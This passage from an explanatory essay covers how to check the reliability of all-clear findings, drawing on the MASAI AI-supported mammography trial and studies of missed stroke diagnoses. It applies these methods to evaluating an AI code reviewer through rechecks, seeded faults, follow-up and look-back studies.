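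A low error rate may reflect how few items were faulty to begin with, rather than how well the reviewer searched. If only 1 item in 500 is faulty and a reviewer approves everything without checking, there is about a 55% chance that a perfect recheck of 300 items will find no errors. An upper limit of 1% on the error rate is good evidence of a real search if 10% of the items were originally faulty, but no evidence if only 0.2% were.

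The recheck can also put a lower limit on sensitivity. Suppose the reviewer has correctly reported 45 faults and given 860 null findings. If at most 1% of the null findings are wrong, the reviewer missed at most about 9 faults, so it caught at least 45 of 54, or 83%. If the recheck catches only half of the wrong null findings, the reviewer may have missed 17 faults, and the lower limit falls to 73%.

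### Cancers that appear between screenings

Sometimes the best way to check a null finding is to wait and see whether a problem appears. Women who have a normal mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) usually return for another in a year or two. If a doctor diagnoses breast cancer before then, it is called an interval cancer. Screening programmes count these cancers to judge how far to trust a normal result.

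Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram and the reader overlooked them, but others were too faint for anyone to see or had not yet begun to grow. The number of interval cancers therefore measures how far patients can rely on a normal result, which is what matters to them, but it can't show how well the reader did unless someone looks at the old images again.

The largest test of AI by this measure is the Swedish trial MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final result for 105,915 women. The trial randomly assigned half of them to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them.

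| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and they don't show that a normal result is more trustworthy with AI than without it.

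The improvement in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening, so it is less decisive than it looks. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, so the rates imply about 82 and 93 interval cancers. If sensitivity is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening, the radiologists must have found about 340 with AI and 260 without. This fits the 29% increase in detection that AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports from earlier results of the same trial.

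Screening with AI found nearly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared during follow-up. Without AI, some of the other extra cancers might have been diagnosed after follow-up ended, and finding those early could save lives. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Either way, the interval cancer rate is a better guide than sensitivity to how reliable a normal mammogram is over the next two years.

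The trial showed that radiologists could do 44% less reading without a clear loss in the quality of their null findings. That is a substantial benefit for a service short of radiologists. The trial did not test an AI system giving the all-clear alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

Software teams can follow up their null findings too, by recording which reviewed changes later needed a repair. This is less reliable than follow-up in cancer screening, where women return for further tests and a growing cancer eventually causes symptoms. A security flaw can go unnoticed for ten years until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody uses produces no bug reports. A lack of later reports is good evidence for a null finding only if many people use the code or somebody keeps checking it.

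### Working backwards from missed cases

A look-back study starts with people who turned out to have a serious disease and searches their records for a recent visit at which a doctor sent them home. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, examined 187,188 hospital admissions for stroke in nine US states and looked for an emergency visit in the previous 30 days that ended with the patient going home.

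In 12.7% of the admissions, the patient had made such a visit and the doctor had diagnosed something other than a problem with the brain's blood supply. Many of those visits must have been coincidences, since somebody with a sprained ankle can have a stroke three weeks later. In 1.2% of the admissions, the earlier diagnosis was a harmless headache or dizziness, which are common early signs of stroke. The researchers call these "probable" misses and treat 1.2% to 12.7% as a plausible range.

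Back pain and abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause, provided a test of this reasoning. Visits for those complaints were spread evenly over the 30 days before the stroke, as coincidences should be. Visits for headache and dizziness were concentrated in the last few days, so most were probably connected with the stroke.

The study also found that false reassurance was more common among younger stroke patients. Probable misses made up about 4% of stroke admissions among people aged 18 to 44 but only 0.6% among those aged 75 or over. Doctors may have been right to consider a stroke unlikely in a young person with a headache, but a hospital that wanted to reduce its misses could start with younger patients.

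The 12.7% is a share of the strokes, so it doesn't mean that one reassured patient in eight goes on to have a stroke. In *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge*, Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026) started with the patients instead. They followed 77,315 people in southern California whom emergency doctors had sent home after a visit for dizziness. Within 30 days, 94 of them, or about 1 in 830, were hospitalized with a stroke. Of those, 33 died or went on to a care facility or hospice.

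Some of the 94 strokes were probably unrelated to the visit. More than half were in a part of the brain where a stroke less often causes dizziness. But the count would miss any small stroke that never led to a hospital stay.

Both kinds of figure can be true of the same hospitals. If all 94 strokes were misses, those strokes would be only 0.12% of the reassured patients. But if the hospitals had seen, say, 940 strokes in total, they would have missed 10%. A patient deciding whether to believe the doctor needs the first percentage, while a hospital judging how well its doctors spot strokes needs the second.

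A comparison group helps separate missed problems from coincidences. Relias Media's *Isolated Dizziness and Vertigo Are Rarely Caused by Stroke* describes a study of 41,794 people in Ontario who were sent home with a diagnosis of a harmless inner-ear problem. Only 76 of them, or 0.18%, later had a stroke, but their risk over 30 days was 9.3 times that of similar patients with kidney stones. At the kidney-stone patients' rate, only about 8 would have had a stroke. The other 68 weren't necessarily missed diagnoses, because people who get dizzy may already be at higher risk of stroke. Still, a null finding that leaves patients with about nine times the comparison group's risk is weaker than it looks from the 0.18% alone. Johns Hopkins Medicine has turned this idea into a routine hospital measure that compares the observed rate of strokes after a "benign dizziness" diagnosis with an expected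 rate.

Hospitals can automate part of the search. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes programs that scan electronic records for warning signs, such as an unexpected return to the emergency department, and flag cases for someone to review. A software team could do the same with emergency repairs by tracing each one to the change that introduced the bug and checking whether the AI reviewer had passed that change. The discovery of memory faults in curl after a report of none was a look-back of this kind, with two cases.

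### Which method answers which question

A team with a new reviewer can plant faults and run paired tests within days, but follow-up may take years. So the team will usually have to base its initial trust in the reviewer on tests, then revise that trust as rechecks and real failures come in.

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Can the reviewer tell a faulty version from a sound one? | Matched pairs, with all four outcomes reported |
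| How likely is it to catch a given kind of fault? | Seeded faults, preferably old real ones |
| Will it do as well in daily work as in the test? | A test set with everyday faults at the everyday rate |
| What share of its null findings are wrong? | A recheck of a random sample by a better method |
| How safe is a case after it passes? | Follow-up, with a comparison group |
| Which faults get past it, and where? | A look-back from known failures |
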